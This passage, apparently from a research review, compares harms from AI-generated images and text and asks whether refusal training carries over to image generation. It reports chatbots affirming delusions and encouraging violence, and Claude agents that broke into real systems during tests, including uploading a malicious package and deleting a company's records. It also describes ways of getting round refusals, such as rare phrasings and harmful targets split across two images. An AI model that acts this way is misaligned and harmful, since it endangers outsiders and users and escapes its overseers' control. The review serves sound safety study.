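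The totals in the millions count sexualised images, and they include an unknown number that wronged nobody, because none of the definitions behind them test for consent. The CCDH counted a picture as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition covers Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, the creators' pictures of themselves, and sexualised pictures of women who do not exist. Copyleaks tried to count non-consensual images. Its conservative estimate for December 31 was about one a minute in the stream it observed, according to Indicator. That is far below the CCDH's 190 sexualised images a minute, but the stream may have been a small part of the total output.

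In another respect, the totals are too low because they cover only the public account, not pictures made in the app or on the website, where the "Edit Image" button sent users. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in the app or on the website. Outsiders also have limited means of checking. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, told NBC News that it could not search behind Grok's paywall. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

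Even an exact count of images would not show how many people they depict. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about eleven per person. At that ratio, the 1.8 million images in the Times estimate would depict roughly 160,000 women. The number of images per person could be lower for Grok, since many users altered a stranger's photograph once, or much higher. *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026) reports on a Wyoming woman who alleges that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from one photograph of her as a child.

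### Files, reports and children

Headlines about generated child sexual abuse material often confuse files, reports and victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 files, all realistic AI-generated images or videos that analysts identified in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) counts 491 reports containing such material that the charity received, up from 193.

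Both can be right, because one report may contain a single file or hundreds. The figures work out to about 36 files per report in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Reports can also rise because more people know about a hotline or because the same collection appears on several sites.

The material also shifted toward video. Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reports that AI-generated videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the Internet Watch Foundation counted files the same way in both years, still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of abuse videos made without AI.

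AI-generated material is still a small but growing part of what the charity handles. The charity dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and analysts identified AI-generated material in about one in 635 of them. Analysts may miss fakes that look like photographs. In October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI-generated images between January and June than in all of 2025.

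These figures do not measure how many children are harmed. Some generated images show a child who does not exist, though UNICEF considers these images harmful for reasons other than injury to that child. Others alter photographs of a real child, perhaps one who was abused years ago, and a single child may appear in hundreds of files. A fake nude of a classmate that circulates in a private group chat may never be reported to a hotline.

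The same caution applies in the United States. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national CyberTipline for reports of child exploitation, told NBC News in April that members of the public were describing incidents in which someone may have used Grok to exploit children or abuse survivors. NCMEC had not researched Grok's capabilities. It gave no count of the incidents, and even a confirmed CyberTipline total would count only reports.

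Reports by children about themselves come closer to a count of victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes Report Remove, a confidential service that the charity runs with the helpline Childline. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* states that the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed that someone had faked the imagery, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those pictures may come from ordinary editing software, and a child may report more than once. The total excludes children who don't know that the pictures or the service exist.

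Surveys can reach some of the children who never file a report. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol studied 11 countries and estimated that images of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of these countries, one child in 25 was affected. The estimate is more useful here than any count of files because it counts people. It still relies on children knowing what happened and being willing to say so, and it does not show how many cases involved Grok or any other particular tool.

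### Effects on the people depicted

Maddie said she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted". An influencer who goes by BBJess told Bloomberg that websites had finally begun taking down fake nudes of her when Grok began producing many more, and that the posts got worse after she objected publicly. The performer who had survived cancer said that blocking Grok did not work and that she could not leave X because her income depended on it.

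On X, the woman depicted was often among the first to see the fake. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* that an abuser using older "nudify" tools had to find an app, make the picture, download it and post it somewhere else, whereas with Grok he could ask for the picture in the replies to a woman's own post and be sure that she would see it. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told Truthdig that the abuse can be life-threatening, and referred to victims who died by suicide after blackmail with AI-generated images.

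The Canadian commissioner lists other risks, including lost jobs, cyberbullying and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish pictures unless the victim sends money or more pictures. These accounts show that severe harm happens but not how often, because the people who speak to reporters and lawyers are unlikely to be typical. Some people in such pictures never find out about them, and a follow-up study would need to find these people without telling them something they would rather not know.

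### Deceived audiences, false scenes and fraud

xAI had foreseen some of these dangers. Its privacy assessment, which the Canadian commissioner quotes, warned that people might use realistic images for blackmail, for financial exploitation or to mislead recipients. It also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given its existing safeguards.

A fake image of a politician can harm people other than the politician and the voters it misleads. For example, a donor may lose money if someone sends them a fake picture of a candidate with a request for funds. Because only the candidate is depicted, a rule requiring consent to the use of a person's likeness would protect voters and donors only indirectly.

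In AI Forensics' sample of Grok images, 6% showed public figures, and about a third of those, or roughly 2% of the sample, showed political figures. Some of these were probably jokes or satire. The researchers also found propaganda for the Nazis and for Islamic State, which can do harm even without an identifiable victim.

These proportions fit Raza's argument that researchers prepared for the wrong fakes. But the number of images is a poor measure of deception, because one convincing fake just before an election could reach more people than thousands of bikini edits. Tests such as NewsGuard's on election images measure what a generator will produce, but not how many people believe it.

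Fraud is even harder to count from public posts, because fraudsters send forged receipts or fake photographs of damage directly to their intended victims. A victim may lose money without learning that the image was fake, and police or bank records of the loss may not mention an image. Sextortion overlaps with intimate abuse because the person depicted is also the person who pays.

### Harm to users and other viewers

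Image models can also hurt the people who use them. A user who asks for something innocent may get something frightening or sexual. According to NBC News, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine's "Spicy" mode made topless videos of Taylor Swift without the user asking for nudity. This affected both the user, who received unrequested sexual material, and Swift, who was the subject of a fake nude.

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest look at how viewers react. The researchers recruited 637 annotators, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts that people wrote to provoke unsafe images. Each annotator saw about 50 pairs and rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. The annotators also left 5,372 optional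 comments.

Annotators mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times in their comments. One said a grotesque picture gave them "the chills". Several reacted to a sleeping man covered in what looked like blood, although the prompt had asked for red paint. Distorted faces and misplaced limbs disturbed people even when the subject was harmless. Fear was also common in comments on pictures that annotators had rated as not harmful, so a safety test that records only whether a picture is harmful would miss some of this distress.

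Every group of annotators rated the harm to others above the harm to themselves. Men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The gap between the two ratings was smallest among Black annotators, at 0.14, and largest among Latinx annotators, at 0.39. After the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, women still rated the images as more harmful than men did, so the depiction of women does not explain the difference between men's and women's ratings.

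This gives little support to the separate-problem view, because the "others" in the question were other people looking at the picture, and the study did not measure harm to a person depicted. People also tend to assume that disturbing media affects others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. The annotators were paid to look at pictures that someone else had requested, so their reactions are only a rough guide to how users feel about their own results. The low averages, close to 1 out of 4 on prompts written to cause trouble, suggest that most single pictures upset viewers only mildly, but the study does not cover repeated exposure, such as a user who returns every night for images of self-harm.

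### Counting people instead of pictures

The Grok figures leave little doubt that an image service can harm a great many people who never used it, but they don't measure the number of victims or how harm to outsiders compares with harm to users. They also come from public posts, which make it easy to count images of women in bikinis but don't show which users were frightened. Comparing image models with chatbots would require measuring harm the same way for both.

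A large survey of the general population could help measure how many people are harmed by AI-generated images and text. It would ask people whether anyone had used AI to make a sexual or false picture of them in the past year, or to write something sexual or false about them, and whether their own use of either kind of tool had harmed them. Repeating the survey with the same people would help separate the effects of the abuse from problems they already had. Because many victims never learn of the pictures, researchers would also need a random sample of requests from the companies' records, including private requests, and an estimate of how many different real people appear in the uploaded photographs.

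Part of that may become possible in Canada, where X Corp. and xAI have agreed to give the privacy commissioner an independent audit of Grok's safeguards each year, with statistics on how well they work. The commissioner has not asked for a count of the people depicted.

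## Who is harmed by generated text

A chatbot company can search its own logs for users in distress, but nobody can search for every woman Grok depicted. Some large-scale figures therefore support the belief that text mainly harms the person typing, though companies have looked mostly for harm to users, and such searches find few victims outside the conversation.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society converted the shares to about 1.2 million people talking about suicide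 and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, consulted clinicians about them, and estimated how much real traffic matched. It warned that the results could change materially, because such conversations are rare and a detector that catches most of them also raises false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and that a detector flags 90% of those users and mistakenly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 0.19% of all users, nearly twice the true share, and slightly more than half of those flagged would not be planning suicide. A detector can also miss people who only hint at their plans.

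The figures count distress, which a chatbot may have worsened, eased or left unchanged. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Counting users cannot show whether she would have told a person if the chatbot had not been there. The figures also cannot be used to compare harm to users with harm to other people, because OpenAI did not report the share of users who talk about hurting someone else.

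### Delusion and dependence

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

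Transcripts seldom show what a user did next, so the study mainly measures potential harm. But in some conversations, users described acting on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, or regretted sending personal messages that it had written. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore miss the problem, and might train its model in ways that make the problem worse.

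*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages in their chat logs for 28 kinds of behaviour. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, but people already attached to a chatbot may also be more likely both to talk romantically and to keep chatting.

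This sample cannot show how common such spirals are, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Some of the users also exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, which is far from typical. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* summarises OpenAI's first report on teenagers, which found that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours without a break.

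Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models by giving them 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The newer models' replies still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. But each test starts from a conversation that an older model helped shape, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would have let the conversation reach that point. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

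### What the lawsuits allege

The families' lawsuits go further than this research by claiming that a chatbot caused a death. Adam Raine's parents are among dozens of private plaintiffs suing OpenAI. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) describes another case, in which parents say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe.

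Digital Trends also summarises a Wall Street Journal article that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Such a list cannot establish cause, because more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week and some would die by suicide after using it even if it had no effect on them. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they include the chatbot's replies, but courts still have to decide how much those replies contributed.

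On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Arizona and five other states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and misled the public about its safety. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave harmful medical advice and encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports a further allegation that ChatGPT encouraged minors to keep things from their parents.

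The states have not proved these claims in court. OpenAI told The Verge that no system is perfect and that it had introduced age-specific protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The suits rely largely on consumer-protection law, which focuses on the people who use a product, so they are a poor guide to how harm divides between users and everyone else.

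### Violence against other people

Some of the same lawsuits concern people who never used a chatbot. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. If the allegation is true, the same conversations harmed both the user and a third party, and a better response to the son might also have protected his mother.

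Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) reports that detectives investigating the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School found eight months of conversations between the attacker and the chatbot, which allegedly gave advice about a "hypothetical" attack. Even if a court accepts that account, it will have to consider whether the advice changed what the attacker did.

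The logs that Moore and colleagues collected show how chatbots respond to violent thoughts. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. When users expressed thoughts of hurting others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and a third in others. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he revive her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

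These results come from 82 messages in a handful of unusual logs. They suggest that developers had prepared their chatbots better for danger to the user than for danger to others, but they don't show how often violence follows. The automated labels for violent thoughts were also unreliable. Two researchers checked all 133 messages the model had labelled this way and rejected the label for 51.

### Lies, harassment and fraud

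Generated text can defame someone even when the user is neither violent nor malicious. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim that the Georgia radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist who received the claim did not believe or publish it, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, he read the false claim that he had murdered two of his sons. He was both the user and the subject of the claim, so his case does not fit neatly into either harm to users or harm to third parties.

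Deliberate harassment can consist mostly of text. James Florence, a Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025, set up sexual chatbots that posed as a university professor and gave strangers her home address. She was identifiable and had no part in the conversations, much like the women in Grok's pictures. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version in ordinary use, where Claude scripted romantic messages for users, sometimes with tactics for manipulating the other person, and labelled people it knew only from a user's description as "toxic" or "narcissistic".

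Fraudsters use generated text to reach their victims and to run their businesses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined their own ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot that talked to the targets. CyberScoop reports that a scam centre probably based in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write fraudulent material, organise schedules, and assign desks and living quarters to workers. OpenAI can see such requests on its own service, but it cannot see how much money the victims lost or how much of it the scammers would have taken without ChatGPT.

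### Influence campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

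OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact at five, the second-highest level on its scale and the highest it had given any operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The rating concerned reach, to which AI seems to have contributed only modestly. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a far-right Polish politician responded to news of it. The operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so their reports are weak evidence of what they achieved.

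Generated text mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists, polished their articles with ChatGPT and placed nearly 100 of them in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators' social media comments usually drew likes and replies in the single or double digits. The articles' readers were third parties, and nobody has measured how many changed their minds.

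### Agents that broke into other people's systems

An agent is a language model that can use software tools. Its text can run a program or log in to a computer, so a harmful output may take effect without a person reading it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude agents broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had asked the models to attack a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

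In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that its internet access was real.

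This is better evidence than the lawsuits offer because a company is admitting what its own models did to outsiders. It is not evidence about ordinary use, since the models were instructed to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI, in which an experimental model entered several networks in July and spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

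### Cases on both sides

Documented cases exist for both kinds of output and both kinds of victim.

| | Harm to the user | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The logs of Moore and colleagues show chatbots endorsing the delusions of people who reported psychological harm | A Claude agent deleted a real company's records during a test, as Anthropic disclosed |
| Image | Grok Imagine made topless videos of Taylor Swift for a user who had not asked for nudity | Grok put Maddie, a 23-year-old student, in a bikini at a stranger's request |

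One example proves only that a type of harm occurs. The cases also differ in severity. The image case involving a user is the mildest, and it also harmed Swift.

Counting incidents would show how common each type is, but the available collections are strongly biased. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and abuses, draws heavily on news reports, and journalists tend to cover dramatic cases with a victim who is willing to speak. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues analysed about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Faked human likenesses featured in many of the most common tactics, but this does not establish that images and cloned voices do more damage than text, because the study covered only deliberate misuse. It excluded cases where a chatbot deepens its user's delusions without anyone intending it,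 just as OpenAI's mental-health figures exclude the people a user might hurt.

Many incidents also involve more than one kind of output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign that used ChatGPT for posts and code and also included an AI-edited picture of a data centre. A researcher could count either campaign as text, as images or as both, and the choice could change the totals.

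### The differences that remain

Instructions for an attack harm nobody until someone follows them, so the harm may still be prevented if the user reconsiders or if a friend or the police intervene. An abusive picture, by contrast, harms the woman in it once someone shares it or, if Qiwei and colleagues are right about consent, as soon as it exists.

This difference depends more on the content than on whether it is text or a picture. A false accusation can damage a man's reputation as soon as someone believes it, and Florence's chatbots put a woman at risk by giving out her address. A forged receipt is a picture, but it harms no one until someone relies on it. Agents weaken the distinction further because their text can do damage without any further human action.

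Defamation harms people when others believe it, so a quick correction can repair much of the damage from a false accusation. Labelling a fake nude as fake does little for the woman it depicts, because the image can humiliate her even when viewers know it isn't real. A sexual story about a classmate can also humiliate her when every reader knows it is invented. A picture lets people recognise her without reading her name, but none of these studies measures how much more a picture hurts than text.

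Text and image models differ more clearly in the harm they do to users. The most serious evidence of this harm comes from long conversations in which a chatbot repeatedly responded to what users told it. Evidence that image generators harm their users in this way is much weaker. The premise that text can seriously harm its users is therefore fairly well supported, but the premise that it rarely harms anyone else is not.

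Better data could show how large these differences are. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Those records would be more useful if they included who was hurt, what the model produced and whether anyone had to act on the output before the harm occurred. Any random sample of requests would have to cover both text and image services.

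Establishing cause is harder, but the retirement of GPT-4o offers one way to test for it. Researchers could compare the rate of mental-health crises among its heaviest users before and after they lost access, and do the same for similar people who used other chatbots. If the rate fell only among the GPT-4o users, that would suggest the model had contributed. Researchers would have to account for distress caused by losing the chatbot itself.

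## Does refusal training carry over from text to images?

If text and image safety are one problem, a model that declines to write something should also decline to draw it. This applies only to how the model has learned to respond to harmful requests, since a company can also block images with software outside the model.

### How a language model learns to decline

After training a language model on examples of refusals, developers can add preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same request. If a user asks for a threatening letter, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is the letter.

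A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model during training with a frozen copy from before it. For each pair, a program computes

margin = log [P_new(refusal) / P_old(refusal)] − log [P_new(letter) / P_old(letter)]

and adjusts the weights to increase the margin. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the letter, the margin rises from 0 to about 1.39. The calculation is easy for text because the probability of a reply is just the product of its token probabilities. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

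### Preference training for diffusion models

A plain diffusion model produces only pictures, so it can learn to draw something else in place of a harmful image but not to write a refusal. Each training pair therefore consists of two pictures, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt about a street fight, the preferred picture might show two people arguing and the rejected one a bloody wound.

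There is no simple way to compute the probability of a finished picture, however. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a workaround called Diffusion-DPO, which uses the model's error in estimating noise as a substitute. The smaller the error on a noisy copy of a picture, the more likely the method assumes the model is to generate that picture. With E for the error, the training objective is roughly

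Δ = [E_new(safe) − E_old(safe)] − [E_new(unsafe) − E_old(unsafe)]

loss = −log σ(−kΔ)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and k sets the strength of the training. The loss shrinks as Δ falls, so training favours changes that help the model more with the safe picture than with the unsafe one.

While trying to improve picture quality, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Diffusion-SDPO*) found that this objective can improve even when the model's errors on both pictures grow. Suppose both errors start at 0.10, and training raises them to 0.12 for the safe picture and 0.20 for the unsafe one. Δ is then −0.08, which counts as progress. Their method limits how hard training pushes the model away from the rejected picture, so that the error on the preferred one does not grow. Developers who use the unmodified objective for safety could damage harmless pictures along with harmful ones.

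Other work, such as *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), uses rewards instead of fixed pairs. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows examples of successful safety training. Its test prompts include an assassin striking a victim and a boudoir photo shoot of Elon Musk. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit content, while the retrained version produced harmless alternatives. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

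A harmless substitute image can be as effective as a refusal at protecting the person who would have been depicted, because the model never produces the abusive picture. It does less for a user in distress, because someone who asks for a picture of self-harm and receives a landscape gets no explanation and no helpline number.

### Refusals in models that can write

A chatbot connected to an image tool can refuse by not calling the tool. An autoregressive unified model can refuse in a similar way within one network, because its next token can begin either a sentence or a picture. Refusal training can change which is more likely.

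In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Janus-Pro, an open unified model, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught the model to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase that rarely appears online. Then they trained it to refuse ordinary requests for feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept requests for other things.

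The model refused 89% of requests for feet that used the ordinary word, and it still agreed to draw everything else. It refused only 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. Refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but the rare phrase produced fewer refusals in every run. The model could still draw feet when the researchers made it start its reply with a picture, which skipped the decision to refuse, so training had not removed the ability.

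Aerni and colleagues connect this to a wider mismatch between what unified models can draw and what they can describe. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine film posters from memory and separately to describe them. About 6% of the details they checked were wrong or missing in the pictures, compared with 45% in the descriptions. A model with this weakness might approve a request because it cannot describe what the picture will contain.

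The experiment with feet shows that refusal training can fail when the wording of a request changes. A text-only chatbot might fail in the same way if someone used slang that its refusal training had not covered. The experiment does not measure transfer from text to images, because both refusal rates are for picture requests.

Refusals also seem to depend heavily on words when a model reads images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that accept pictures and answer in text. When the written question was openly harmful, five refused more than 90% of the time, whatever picture came with it. When only the picture was harmful, nine refused less than 26% of the time. Pictures of written text produced more refusals, apparently because the models read the words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) tries to close the gap between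 text and pictures by applying internal refusal signals found in text to harmful pictures.

Both papers study images that a model receives, not images it generates. Their results still matter for image editing, because a model that detects harm mainly from text could miss an instruction that is abusive only because of the uploaded photograph.

### What UniSAFE measured

UniSAFE, a March 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests both image and text output. In four of its seven tasks, the model produces an image by following a written prompt, editing an image, combining two images, or editing an image over four turns. In the other three, it responds in text to a written request, a request inside an image, or an image paired with a question.

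The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help build the tests. They began with short descriptions of harmful elements, such as "knife attack", and placed each in an ordinary scene, such as two people in a kitchen. Each combined scene was a target, which they adapted to every task with the same kind of output, either images or text. Two experts checked each target and its tests, and a third settled disagreements. The 781 targets for the four image tasks and 1,226 for the three text tasks yielded 6,802 test cases.

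Lee and colleagues ran the tests on 15 models. The table gives attack success rates for five of them.

| Model | Text to image | Combining two images | Text to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 34.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 43.5% | 36.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 28.2% | 43.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | Not supported | 50.3% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | Not supported | 15.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models are generally less safe when they produce images than when they produce text. But the safety gap between the two ranges from 45 percentage points for Show-o to slightly below zero for Nexus-GEN, and much of it may be unrelated to refusal training.

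The last three models in the table have open weights. Lee and colleagues found no sign that any open model they tested refused harmful requests, so the results for these three cannot show whether refusals carry over from text to images. Show-o probably produced harmful text less often because its language model is weak. Its successor, Show-o2, has a more capable language model and produced harmful text in 54.1% of the same tests.

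The Gemini figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures, so the gap between their attack success rates doesn't show what either model learned from training on the other kind of output. The gap also depends on which model judges the outputs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the attack success rate was 45.4% for pictures and 22.6% for text. With GPT-5 Nano as the judge, the rates were 48.9% for pictures and 52.3% for text, so text had the higher rate.

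Lee and colleagues checked the AI judges against three people who rated a smaller sample. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the average severity ratings from the AI judges and the people had a correlation of 0.962, so they rose and fell together, though individual comparisons could still differ. On the scale from 0 to 3, the people rated Gemini's text as more harmful than its pictures (1.69 against 1.42). They rated GPT-5's pictures as more harmful than its text (0.92 against 0.63), as did all three AI judges.

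GPT-5 provides the clearest evidence of a gap between text and images. In its text tasks, most refusals came from the model, which wrote that it could not help. In its image tasks, every recorded refusal came from the surrounding system, as an error or an empty result. This suggests that GPT-5 relies on refusal training to block text requests and on filters outside the model to block image requests.

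However, the method could have missed some refusals by the model, because the researchers identified them by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters of a reply. If a language model inside the image service declined a request and the service returned only an error, the researchers would have counted that as a block by the system. OpenAI could determine from its own logs whether this happened.

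The figures of 26.4% and 6.2% are not directly comparable, partly because the image and text tests cover some different topics. Only the image tests include copyright and the use of a person's likeness, and only the text tests include cyberattacks, private information and scams. If GPT-5 refuses requests for famous cartoon characters less often than requests for malicious code, it will seem less safe with images even if it treats shared topics the same way in text and images.

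The image tasks share their targets, so comparing them with one another avoids this problem. When the researchers split a target across two innocent-looking pictures, GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% to 34.8%. That increase is better evidence than the difference between pictures and text, and it shows that safeguards can weaken even when the output is always a picture.

### Better understanding can make a model less safe

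A model needs to understand a harmful request both to refuse it and to carry it out. Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with five unified models. They turned off all outside safeguards and generated ten pictures for each prompt, or 82,880 in total. Each model's unsafe score is the share of its pictures that a moderation program classed as unsafe.

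On the researchers' detailed, full-sentence prompts, the two diffusion models scored 28% and 20%, while the unified models ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61% for Janus Pro. When the researchers translated these prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they could not follow the instructions, but some unified models still produced unsafe pictures.

Much of this difference comes from pictures that failed to come out properly. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts based on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled or meaningless pictures for 80% of the harmful prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. No unified model did so more than 5.5% of the time. The moderation program classed nearly all the garbled pictures as safe, so a model that garbles 80% of its pictures can hardly have an unsafe score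 above 20%, even if all the others are harmful.

The researchers conclude that the unified models looked less safe because they understood the prompts better, not because their developers had trained them less carefully. Results from a second classifier weaken the general claim that unified models are less safe. It rated the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell as more unsafe than the unified model Janus on both the short and long versions of the researchers' template prompts. This classifier agreed with human labels 73.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the main one, so its results deserve less weight.

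UniSAFE found a similar effect among open models, which produced harmful pictures in 27.6% of the tests that combined two images, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial systems. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the combined instructions. Improving such a model without teaching it to refuse would probably raise its attack success rate.

### Image models released in 2026

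Newer image services can reliably block some harmful requests. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) asked four of them to draw signs, each bearing one of 100 hateful statements. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 6% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image for 19%, Ideogram 4.5 for 53%, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro for 97%.

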